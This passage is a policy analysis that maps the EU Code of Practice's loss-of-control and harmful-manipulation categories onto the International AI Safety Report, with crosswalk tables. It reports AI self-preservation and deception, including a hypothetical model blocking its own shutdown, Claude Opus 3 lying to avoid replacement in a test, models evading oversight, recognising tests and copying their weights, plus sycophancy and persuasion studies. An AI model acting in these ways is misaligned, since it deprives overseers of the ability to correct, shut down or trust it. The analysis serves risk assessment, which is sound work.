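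Samwald and colleagues set a lower bar. Under the Code, it is enough that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these three abilities counts, and because of the word "reliably", an off switch that usually works may not be enough. The loss doesn't have to last. Appendix 1.2 of the Code lists being "difficult or impossible to reverse" as a contributing characteristic of systemic risks, not an essential one.

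Suppose a model manages a railway's timetable and the operators decide to shut it down. The model changes the login permissions to block the command and keeps running for an hour, until engineers cut the power. This fits the Code's category, because for an hour people couldn't reliably shut the model down. The severity of the risk depends on what the model could have done to the railway in that time. The incident doesn't fit the Report's definition of loss of control, because the engineers had a clear path to regaining control and took it. The Report would still class it as a malfunction, but as a reliability issue. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues separate loss of control from present-day cases of unwanted behaviour and refer readers to the section on reliability for those cases.

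Suppose a benefits agency lets AI systems decide every claim. Its officials could overrule or switch off any of the systems, but they haven't done so for years because the decisions seem good, and the caseworkers who used to do the job have left. The officials still have the abilities in the Code's definition, so on a plain reading this isn't loss of control under the Code. The 2025 Report is less consistent. Its definition of control also refers to an ability, which the officials have kept, yet the same subsection describes very similar situations as a version of loss of control. The two passages fit together if switching the systems off would leave the agency unable to pay anyone, because the officials would then have no clear path back to control.

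A small change would bring the agency within the Code's category. If its systems made decisions too quickly, or for reasons too obscure, for officials to correct them, the officials could no longer "reliably direct" the models. The category therefore excludes cases where officials could supervise the systems but don't.

The word "humans" in the Code's definition is also ambiguous. If a criminal steals a model, its developer can no longer shut that copy down, but the criminal can. The 2025 Report's definition excludes this case because somebody still controls the model. The Code's wording could include it, since some humans have lost the ability to shut the model down. The drafters probably didn't intend that reading, because it would also make every open-weight release a loss of control, as a developer can't recall a model that the public has downloaded. The Code lists vulnerability to theft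 among the sources of systemic risk, so a company should consider it either way.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no clear common definition of loss of control in the literature and proposes three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The railway model's hour falls far short of the strict grade, which is permanent and affects every country. If the hour did no damage, it is probably a deviation, which the Playbook doesn't count as loss of control but treats as a possible early warning.

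*The Missing Boundary* (2026) bases its definition on the operator's rules. An agent's run counts as loss of control if the agent takes an action its operator hasn't authorised, that action changes something observable outside the agent, and no safeguard interrupts the change. By this test, an agent that deletes one forbidden file is a case of loss of control even if its operator could have switched it off at any time. The benefits agency example doesn't count, because the agency authorised every decision. Anyone who reads that researchers have observed "loss of control", for example in the 2026 incidents with AI agents, therefore needs to check which definition they used before classifying the finding under either list.

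### Three kinds of loss of control

A diagram in the 2025 Report divides loss of control into three kinds, based on whether the AI systems actively undermine human control and, if so, whether somebody designed or instructed them to do it. Each kind is closest to a different one of the Report's three risk classes.

| Kind | Do the systems undermine control? | Did someone want them to? | Closest class |
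|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | No | Doesn't arise | Systemic risks |
| Active and unintended | Yes | No | Malfunctions |
| Active and intended | Yes | Yes | Malicious use |

Researchers have focused mostly on active, unintended loss of control, which is plainly a malfunction. The usual explanation is misalignment between what a system does and what its developers and users intend. Both editions of the Report give a small example, in which an early version of a leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. Nobody had intended that output. The fear is that misalignment could lead a much more capable system to conceal its actions or resist shutdown.

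In active, intended loss of control, a person instructs a system to resist interference, including any later instructions to stop. According to the 2025 Report, one motivated person with a capable enough system might be able to do this, and there has been little work on safeguards against it. If the person wants to cause harm, this is malicious use by definition, although the Report discusses it under malfunctions.

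Other motives are harder to classify. Some AI researchers believe that humanity should hand over control to superior machines, and someone acting on that belief might sincerely deny wanting to hurt anyone. But he would be deliberately causing the outcome that the Report treats as the harm, so malicious use is still the best fit. Bengio and colleagues add that people who become attached to AI systems may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. A person who only wants to protect a system from being switched off, and doesn't foresee what it will do next, intends it to resist shutdown but doesn't intend the damage that follows, so that case is on the border between malicious use and malfunctions.

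In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and then stop supervising them, without any system working against them. They may stop because the decisions are too complex, opaque or fast to check, or because they trust the systems and nobody requires them to check. The 2025 Report links this to research on automation bias, the tendency to rely uncritically on what an automated system recommends. Competition can also lead a company or government to delegate more than it would like in order to keep up with a rival. Delegation, competition and excessive trust are features of how a society uses AI, and are much more like the causes of the Report's systemic risks than like a fault in a product.

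### Losing influence without a faulty system

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how a whole civilisation could lose control passively. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, though not automatically. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work. In the United States, for example, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Firms need workers, and wages make those workers customers whom firms want to please.

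If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A state that gets its revenue from AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens educated, productive and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which depend less on taxing their people and tend to be less responsive to them. Automating the police and army would also remove a traditional limit on governments, which is that soldiers and officers may refuse orders.

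Competition drives the process through choices that are sensible for the people who make them. A firm that has humans review every decision becomes slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and may eventually go out of business. Investors prefer firms that can copy their workforce by buying more computing power. Young people and employers invest less in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more likely to take them over.

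Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy part of society to correct the others can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people can afford to live, but they come to depend on the state just as the state depends less on them. In the worst outcome, humans can no longer command resources or influence events, perhaps not even enough to survive.

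Kulveit and colleagues say that this drift can happen while each AI system successfully follows its local goals. If they are right, an inspector could examine every system in the economy and find nothing wrong with any of them. They regard the loss as effectively irreversible, so the scenario fits the 2025 Report's condition that there is no clear path back. It fits the Code's category poorly, because people might still be able to shut down any particular model after losing their influence over the economy and the state.

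The diagram's caption in the 2025 Report also mentions a related distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" scenarios. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) presents both as hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. In the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, leads to this outcome. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until an event that a healthier society would have survived triggers a collapse.

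Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes by how quickly and by what steps they arrive, whereas the Report's diagram distinguishes active from passive loss of control by who or what undermines control. The smaller disruptions in her accumulative hypothesis include manipulation, cyberattacks, leaks of personal data, discrimination, surveillance and job losses, which come from all three of the Report's classes. They could lead to collapse even if people kept full control of every AI system. The Code's nearest counterpart to her hypothesis is its remark that a systemic risk may be "compounding or cascading", which can apply to a risk in any category.

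Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his view they treat technology as the main actor and include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas new technologies have historically provoked conflict, organised resistance and changes of direction. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank.

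Jedlička's criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they mostly expect resistance to fail, because companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and AI surveillance could make protest less effective. Resistance would have a better chance early on, while firms and armies still needed people and a strike could still hurt them. Successful resistance would also be a path to regaining control, so if Jedlička is right, fewer passive scenarios meet the 2025 Report's definition. His argument bears on how likely gradual disempowerment is, but it doesn't change the mapping.

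### Has an obedient system malfunctioned?

One can also object to calling even the active, unintended kind a malfunction. Kasirzadeh recounts two thought experiments. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible eliminates humans so that they can't switch it off, or uses their bodies as raw material. In the other, attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, a system whose task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

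Both examples rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running and has more resources. The 2025 Report discusses mathematical models that support this idea but cautions that some make unrealistic simplifications, such as treating every way a system could generalise from its training as equally likely.

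The objection is that neither system malfunctioned. Each pursued exactly the objective people gave it, and did so extremely well, so any failure was by the person who wrote the objective.

One reply is that the Report's class covers unintended harm, whether or not a system departs from its specification. It would therefore include a system that kills people while making the paperclips they asked for, since they did not intend to die. The glossary of the 2026 Report supports a similar reply, because Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction there as the failure of a system to operate "as intended by its developer or user". What people specify can differ from what they intend. Both editions call this gap *goal misspecification* and list it as one of the causes of misalignment.

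Experiments have produced this gap on a small scale. The 2025 Report describes one in which people with little time rated summaries written by an AI system. The system learned to write summaries that were increasingly convincing and increasingly false, including made-up quotations that the raters took for real. It got good ratings but failed to do what its developers wanted.

The objection has less force against another cause of misalignment, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers rewarded an AI system for collecting a coin in a video game, but the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location. This system didn't even pursue the objective that its trainers had rewarded.

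The first reply works for paperclips, but if unintended harm is the whole test, malfunctions would include most of the Report's systemic risks. Gradual disempowerment and job losses from automation are both unintended harms. The 2026 glossary avoids this problem by requiring that a system fail to operate as intended. The paperclip maker meets that requirement, because its developer wanted it to make paperclips without killing customers. The systems at the benefits agency don't, because they decide claims just as the officials want. The glossary definition therefore counts active, unintended loss of control as a malfunction, but not the passive kind.

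### How the 2026 Report restates the risk

The 2026 Report's section on loss of control covers only the active kinds. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues say that they discuss scenarios similar to passive loss of control in part under "Risks to human autonomy", a section within systemic risks that also covers people's growing dependence on AI. The writing group knew the literature on the passive kind well, since it included Kasirzadeh as well as Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The section on malfunctions still includes intended loss of control, in which people direct a system to undermine control.

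The section also changes the condition about recovery. Regaining control now has to be "extremely costly or impossible", although the glossary keeps the older phrase about having no clear path. Suppose people could stop a runaway system only by shutting down most of the world's data centres for a month. The older wording would exclude this case because the path is clear, but the newer wording includes it because the shutdown would be extremely costly.

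Bengio and colleagues then set out three factors necessary for loss of control. These closely match the three lists in Appendix 1.3 of the Code, which makes this part of the Report unusually easy to use in an assessment.

| Factor in the 2026 Report | Matching list of sources in the Code | Examples in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| The system has sufficient capabilities | Model capabilities | Operating autonomously, planning far ahead, self-replicating |
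| It has a harmful propensity, a tendency to use them against human control | Model propensities | Misalignment, harmful resistance to changes in its goals |
| People deploy it where it has the opportunity | Affordances and other sources | Access to critical infrastructure, level of human oversight |

Both editions conclude that AI systems at the time of writing lacked the capabilities to bring about loss of control, but the evidence behind this conclusion has become less reassuring. The 2025 edition raised the theoretical possibility that a model might behave well only when it detected that someone was watching. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues report, models regularly recognised test prompts as tests. This is an example of *situational awareness*, a model's ability to use information about itself or its circumstances.

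Some of the evidence comes from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Evaluators gave it a list of unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as complete. In its reasoning, o3 wrote that the tasks made no sense and that this might be "a test scenario". Researchers have also seen models evade oversight in laboratory settings and then make false statements about what they had done.

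Other capabilities lagged behind. Models couldn't reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves to new computers, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. In one laboratory study, though, researchers gave a model what they said were its own weights, and it copied them to a new server. AI agents also tended to lose track of long tasks, though the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This part of the assessment quickly became dated because it uses evidence from before December 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra later worked on AISI's Zero Energy range for many hours without human help.

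The Code treats recognising a test as a form of "self-reasoning", which its definition of loss of control names as a possible origin of the risk. Neither definition counts it as loss of control itself. Filing the evidence only under loss of control would miss some of its importance, because companies also rely on tests to judge whether a model could help with weapons or hacking, and a model that recognises those tests might hide what it can do. The Code therefore requires evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for instance by deliberately scoring low, whichever category they are testing.

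### The entries for loss of control

| Item in the Report | Event in both | Event only in the Report's item | Event only in the Code's loss of control | Match with loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (2025) | A misaligned model copies itself around the world and nobody can stop it | The benefits agency that can't function without its systems | The railway model's hour | Overlaps |
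| Loss of control (2026) | The same misaligned model | None found | The railway model's hour | Contained in |
| Malfunctions | The same misaligned model | A biased hiring tool | A model that a saboteur has built to resist every shutdown | Overlaps |
| Malicious use | The saboteur's model | A fraud with a cloned voice | The misaligned model | Overlaps |
| Systemic risks | Banks everywhere adopt systems whose decisions are too fast for anyone to correct | Job losses from automation | The misaligned model | Overlaps |

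The entry for the 2025 subsection depends on including passive loss of control. This is more than a passing mention in the Report, since it is one of the three branches of the Report's diagram. Someone who strictly applies the Report's definition of control as an ability could still exclude the benefits agency and record "contained in", as for 2026.

The 2026 entry is provisional, as is every entry marked "contained in". A possible exception is a program built on an old, weak model that spreads between computers like a virus until nobody can remove it. The Report's definition could cover this program, but the AI Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and this risk may not be.

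The entry for systemic risks is the least certain of the five. It relies on reading "reliably direct" to cover people who have a working off switch but can't follow what the systems are doing. On a narrower reading, the banks' case falls outside the Code's category and there is no match. A company using that reading might still have to assess the case through the Code's open-ended route, whose examples include risks to economic security and critical sectors.

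## Mapping harmful manipulation: between misuse and harm to society

Harmful manipulation is the Code's fourth category and the hardest to place among the Report's classes. A political consultant who floods voters with lies is clearly engaged in malicious use. But people can also pick up false beliefs from a chatbot that flatters them, or stop believing true reports because so much of what they see online is fake. In those cases there may be no manipulator.

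### Who manipulates whom

Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as enabling the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, where the targets are either large populations or decision-makers with a lot at stake. The means they name include personalised targeting, in which the message depends on what the sender knows about the recipient. The definition emphasises long exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect, but it requires neither, so an AI campaigner that announces itself as an AI could still fall within the category.

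The closest subsection of the 2025 Report is "Manipulation of public opinion", under malicious use. It covers malicious actors who use AI to produce fake text, images or video and spread a narrative. The Code's definition of manipulation doesn't mention malicious actors, although its definitions of CBRN and cyber offence do. It also refers to large populations and high-stakes decision-makers rather than public opinion. A lobbyist who uses a model to deceive a central bank governor in private is manipulating a high-stakes decision-maker but not public opinion. A hoax about a village council election is an attempt to manipulate public opinion, but it targets too few people to count as a large population.

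The Report's subsection also concentrates on content, such as whether people can recognize fake text and whether a watermark (a hidden signature in AI-generated material) would help them. The Code's definition concerns influence, however it is achieved. For example, a model could talk to undecided voters for weeks and tell them only true things, but always leave out whatever would help one side. A detector of fake content would find nothing wrong, even though the voters would end up with a distorted picture.

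The word "distortion" in the Code excludes some of the same cases as "malicious" in the Report. If a party uses AI to send a million voters honest and balanced arguments, neither word fits, and neither list clearly includes the case. But "distortion" describes the effect on the voters, while "malicious" describes the sender's purpose. Suppose a well-meaning health agency runs a persuasive chatbot that gets its facts wrong and misleads millions of people. In the Report this is a malfunction. Under the Code it could be harmful manipulation, if a distortion can count as "strategic" when the agency meant to inform people.

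### Two sections in the 2026 Report

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues renamed the subsection "Influence and manipulation" and widened its scope. They define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which relies on honest arguments and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse, but add that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart. Unlike the Code's definition, theirs has no minimum number of victims, so it includes a swindler who talks one pensioner out of his savings. But theirs is narrower in requiring that the victim not be fully aware of what is happening.

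The International AI Safety Report's section on harmful manipulation is under malicious use and mostly concerns misuse, but it also describes harm that nobody intends. For example, some developers tune companion apps (chatbots made for emotional relationships) to keep users engaged, and some users become dependent on them. Bengio and colleagues also mention that AI systems could manipulate people to escape oversight.

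A separate section, "Risks to human autonomy", is under systemic risks. Autonomy here means the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. The section covers emotional dependence, the loss of skills that people hand over to AI, and the quality of the information they use to make decisions. In one study, three months after doctors began using AI, they were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or about a million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

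The two sections overlap. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, comes up in both. An assessment of harmful manipulation that uses the 2026 Report's evidence should therefore draw on both sections, although they belong to different classes.

### Four cases

| Case | Class in the Report | Harmful manipulation under the Code? |
|---|---|---|
| An operative uses AI to convince millions of voters that polling day has moved | Malicious use | Yes |
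| A company tunes a chatbot for engagement and users become dependent on it | Systemic risks, or malfunctions if the company didn't want this effect | Depends on "strategic" |
| A model deceives officials so that they won't replace it | Malfunctions | Probably, and it may also be loss of control |
| People stop trusting information of any kind | Systemic risks | No |

Both lists were written for cases like the operative's. How to classify the engagement case depends on what the company knows. Suppose it discovers that lonely users stay longer when the chatbot claims it will miss them, and trains the chatbot to say this more often. The company is then planning to change the behaviour of a large population through emotional pressure, so "strategic distortion" fits well. Malicious use fits less well, because the company wants subscriptions and may sincerely believe its users are better off.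 In a more innocent version, the company rewards the model for whatever keeps people chatting and never finds out how the model does it.

The 2026 Report includes an example close to the third case. Researchers told the model Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs and showed it messages suggesting that its managers would shut it down and replace it. In its reasoning, it decided to play dumb, and it told the supposed managers that it wasn't sure how a copy of it had reached another server. Because of that instruction, the example is evidence of ability more than of a natural tendency. If a model did the same thing without being told to defend its goal, the Report would class it as a malfunction.

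Under the Code, deception is one possible origin of loss of control, and deceiving high-stakes decision-makers is also a form of harmful manipulation, so one event can fall into both categories. As with the AI agent that attacks software by itself, it is unclear whether "enabling" covers a model that distorts beliefs directly instead of helping someone else do so. The wider reading is again preferable, because a company that assessed only human manipulators would overlook a danger included in the Code's own list of model tendencies.

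The 2025 Report discusses general loss of trust under "Manipulation of public opinion", but by the class definitions it is a systemic risk, since it can result from widespread use of AI without anybody wanting it. Loss of trust also creates what researchers call the liar's dividend, which lets a politician deceive the public without needing AI, by dismissing a genuine recording as AI-generated. The Code's category doesn't cover general loss of trust, because nobody is targeting anyone. It would cover an operative who spreads contradictory fakes to make voters give up on finding the truth.

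### Flattery that nobody planned

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but trials with users looked good and OpenAI released it.

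If "strategic distortion" requires a person to plan the distortion, the update falls outside the category, because OpenAI wanted a model that people found more helpful.

One could argue that the strategy came from the training process, which favoured replies for their effect on users' ratings, so the resulting model acted as if it were trying to win approval. But a strategy to distort beliefs normally pushes them in a particular direction, and this model had no belief to promote. It would have encouraged a convinced vegan and a convinced carnivore in their opposite views. A defender of the argument can answer that the Code also covers behaviour, and that the training pushed all users towards giving good ratings.

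Even so, the better reading is that the update wasn't harmful manipulation in the Code's sense. The definition requires "targeting", and a product that reaches hundreds of millions of people isn't necessarily targeting them. The answer would change if a company noticed that flattery was distorting its users' judgement, saw that it was also good for business, and kept the update, because the influence would then be part of a plan.

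A company can't ignore sycophancy just because it falls outside the category. Samwald and colleagues list misalignment with human intent and a tendency to manipulate or deceive among the sources of systemic risk. A model that readily flatters people would be useful to an operative who wanted to run thousands of fake friendships, so its sycophancy belongs in the assessment of that scenario. Among the Report's risk classes, the update fits malfunctions best, because the model didn't operate as its developer intended.

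### The crosswalk entries

The table compares the Code's category with the closest subsections of both editions and with all three classes. As with CBRN, whether an event belongs to a class depends on the class definition, not on a passing mention in a subsection.

| Item in the Report | Event in both | Event only in the Report's item | Event only in harmful manipulation | Match with harmful manipulation |
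|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of public opinion (2025) | The operative's campaign | The village hoax | The lobbyist and the central bank governor | Overlaps |
| Influence and manipulation (2026) | The operative's campaign | The swindler and the pensioner | The model that deceives officials | Overlaps |
| Risks to human autonomy (2026) | Companion apps across the market pressure lonely users to stay | Doctors lose the skill of detecting tumours | The operative's campaign | Overlaps |
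| Malicious use | The operative's campaign | A terrorist grows a pathogen | The model that deceives officials | Overlaps |
| Malfunctions | The model that deceives officials | A biased hiring tool | The operative's campaign | Overlaps |
| Systemic risks | The companion apps | Job losses from automation | The operative's campaign | Overlaps |

The entries for autonomy and systemic risks are the weakest because both rely on the companion apps. A reader who sees the apps' emotional pressure as ordinary marketing would say it distorts nothing and record "no match" for both. So might a reader who sees it as deliberate exploitation, by moving the apps to malicious use.

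The 2025 edition has no subsection on autonomy. Someone mapping the risks from that edition alone will find nothing under systemic risks that corresponds to the companion apps, although the definition of that class is broad enough to include them.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The Code's category includes "significantly enhancing" capabilities for persuasion, so an assessor needs a baseline to compare a model with. The best evidence so far compares models with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which.

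In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. The human persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

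The AI models were more persuasive than every human group. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models also moved it 5.6 points more than the tournament's top performers and 8.2 points more than the ordinary workers.

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters improved by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

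The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, at about 50 words every minute and a half. Without that limit, it averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved.

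A third experiment used 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The AI beat them by 5.9 points. In the fourth, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

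The effects faded. The researchers asked participants the questions again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

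These experiments measure persuasion, not whether it distorts people's beliefs. A model that moves someone 13 points towards a well-supported view has arguably improved that person's beliefs. Participants were also bad at judging accuracy. Whether they felt that their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Assessors measuring harmful manipulation therefore need to check whether the claims are true as well as how much opinions change.

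### What makes a model persuasive, and what it changes

Earlier work by the same group is relevant to which models the Code should address. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. It estimated that using ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points of persuasive effect. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

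They also built a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the first model send that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That creates a problem for the Code, because the AI Act limits systemic risks to those "specific to" high-impact capabilities. If a small model with some extra training can persuade people as well as one of the leading models, the risk is less specific to such models than the Code's category implies. The later results against debaters weaken this objection somewhat, since nobody has shown that a small model can do as well as those newer systems.

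Personalisation, which meant giving models information about the person they were talking to, added only about 0.4 points on average, and never more than 1 point with any method. The Code lists personalised targeting as one of its three means of manipulation, but in these experiments supplying many facts worked much better than tailoring them. Bengio and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed, with some studies finding gains of around 3 points.

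Making models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, because telling another model to invent facts produced no significant gain in persuasion. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

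The Code covers behaviour as well as beliefs, and a test of one may predict the other poorly. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

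The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were different from the ones that got the most people to sign the petition. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who did. An operative who wants his own side to act may therefore have little use for the model that scores highest on a test of opinion change, and a company that ran only that test would underestimate what he could do.

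### Getting people to listen

The 2025 Report is much more cautious about real campaigns than these results might suggest. It describes a sequence of making content, distributing it, changing individual beliefs and affecting society. The evidence is strong for the early steps but thin for the later ones. Of the 99 fake news studies in one review, only eight tried to measure direct effects, and they generally found that false stories reached limited and concentrated groups. Some researchers conclude that distribution is the main obstacle for manipulators, in which case better content would help them little.

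The 2026 edition adds that AI companies investigating influence operations on their own systems found little evidence that people widely shared the content. People also have more reason to resist manipulation in real life, where being wrong can have consequences for them and other sources contradict what they have heard.

The persuasion researchers largely agree. People in the experiments were paid for their attention. If a campaign persuaded one voter in a hundred to chat with its AI for 14 minutes, and each of them moved by the full 12.9 points, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points. If the effect then faded as it did in the follow-up, only about 0.02 points would remain several months later. A campaign could do better by concentrating on undecided voters in a close district, or by repeating the conversations, though nobody yet knows their combined effect.

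The distribution argument is strongest for an outsider trying to reach a large population. It is much weaker for the other target the Code names, high-stakes decision-makers, because a manipulator may need to reach only one of them. The experiments also offer little direct evidence about manipulating decision-makers, since strangers in a paid online study are a poor substitute for a minister with advisers.

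The argument is also weak when the influence comes from the chatbot's own developer. A company with 700 million weekly users can already reach a large audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access. The GPT-4o update reached a huge audience without any campaign because its developer already had the users.

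### Why developers disagree about tracking it

Companies that build leading models publish frameworks naming the dangerous capabilities they monitor. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside CBRN, cybersecurity and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, saying it didn't meet the framework's criteria. The framework is for severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

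The fading effects and the difficulty of distribution support OpenAI's decision if one accepts its threshold. A critic can reject that threshold because losing a fair election is a serious harm even if nobody dies, and the Code's definition explicitly mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights. Legislators have also disagreed about this, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, leaves manipulation out of its definition of catastrophic risk.

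By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, so it evidently considers the capability measurable enough to monitor.

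DeepMind's category is narrower than the Code's because it covers only misuse. A company that relied on it alone would miss cases where a model deceives officials for its own ends. OpenAI and Google have both signed the Code, so both have to assess harmful manipulation whatever their own frameworks track. The August 2026 announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists harmful manipulation among the risks of large-scale harm that providers of the most advanced models must address.

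Part of the disagreement arises because the capability is hard to separate from useful ones. In one study cited in the 2026 Report, conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later. A safeguard that made the model worse at changing minds could have prevented this too. Testing also has ethical limits, because researchers can't responsibly try to mislead voters in a real election. Instead, they measure policy opinions, signatures and donations of a few pounds at most, and then have to guess how much more people would resist when the stakes are higher.

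Data on how people actually use models could fill some of the gap. The Signatory Taskforce brings together the AI Office and the companies that have signed the Code. CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the taskforce discussed in July 2026 how such data could support assessments of systemic risk and complement tests before release. The data would be especially valuable for manipulation, because a laboratory can estimate the effect of one conversation, but only the companies can count how many people have long political conversations with their chatbots and how often they come back.

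## Risks in the Report that the four categories leave out

Four of the thirteen risks in the 2025 Report have their own category in the Code: biological and chemical attacks, manipulation of public opinion, cyber offence and loss of control. The nine without one are harm to individuals through fake content, reliability issues, bias, labour market risks, the global AI R&D divide, market concentration and single points of failure, and risks to the environment, privacy and copyright.

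Some of the nine risks involve some of the same events as one of the four categories. Most of the nine also appear elsewhere in the Code, but with weaker duties.

### The completed crosswalk

In each of the 52 cells, an event counts as shared only if a single act satisfies both definitions. The same model could help a fraudster and a terrorist in separate acts, but that doesn't make fraud a CBRN risk. A question mark means the entry would become "no match" on a narrower but still reasonable reading.

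| Risk in the 2025 Report | CBRN | Loss of control | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to individuals through fake content | No match | No match | Overlaps? | Overlaps |
| Manipulation of public opinion | No match | No match | No match | Overlaps (counterpart) |
| Cyber offence | Overlaps | Overlaps | Overlaps (counterpart) | Overlaps |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Contained in (counterpart) | No match | Overlaps | No match |
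| Reliability issues | Overlaps | Overlaps | Overlaps? | Overlaps? |
| Bias | No match | No match | No match | Overlaps? |
| Loss of control | Overlaps? | Overlaps (counterpart) | Overlaps | Overlaps |
| Labour market risks | No match | No match | No match | No match |
| Global AI R&D divide | No match | No match | No match | No match |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | No match | Overlaps? | Overlaps? | No match |
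| Risks to the environment | No match | No match | No match | No match |
| Risks to privacy | No match | No match | Overlaps? | Overlaps? |
| Risks of copyright infringement | No match | No match | No match | No match |

Thirty of the 52 pairs of risk and category do not match, or 39 if every uncertain pair is counted as a non-match. Labour markets, the R&D divide, the environment and copyright match none of the four categories. Bias, market concentration and privacy match a category only on a generous reading. Fake content and reliability each clearly overlap with at least one category, although no category is about either of them.

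The next table lists the events behind the overlaps, except for overlaps between counterparts. In every case, it is easy to find events that fall on only one side. For example, a single scam call is harm through fake content but doesn't fall into any of the four categories.

| Event | Where it fits in the Report | Where it fits in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers use a model to take over a chemical plant and release gas | Cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | Cyber offence; CBRN |
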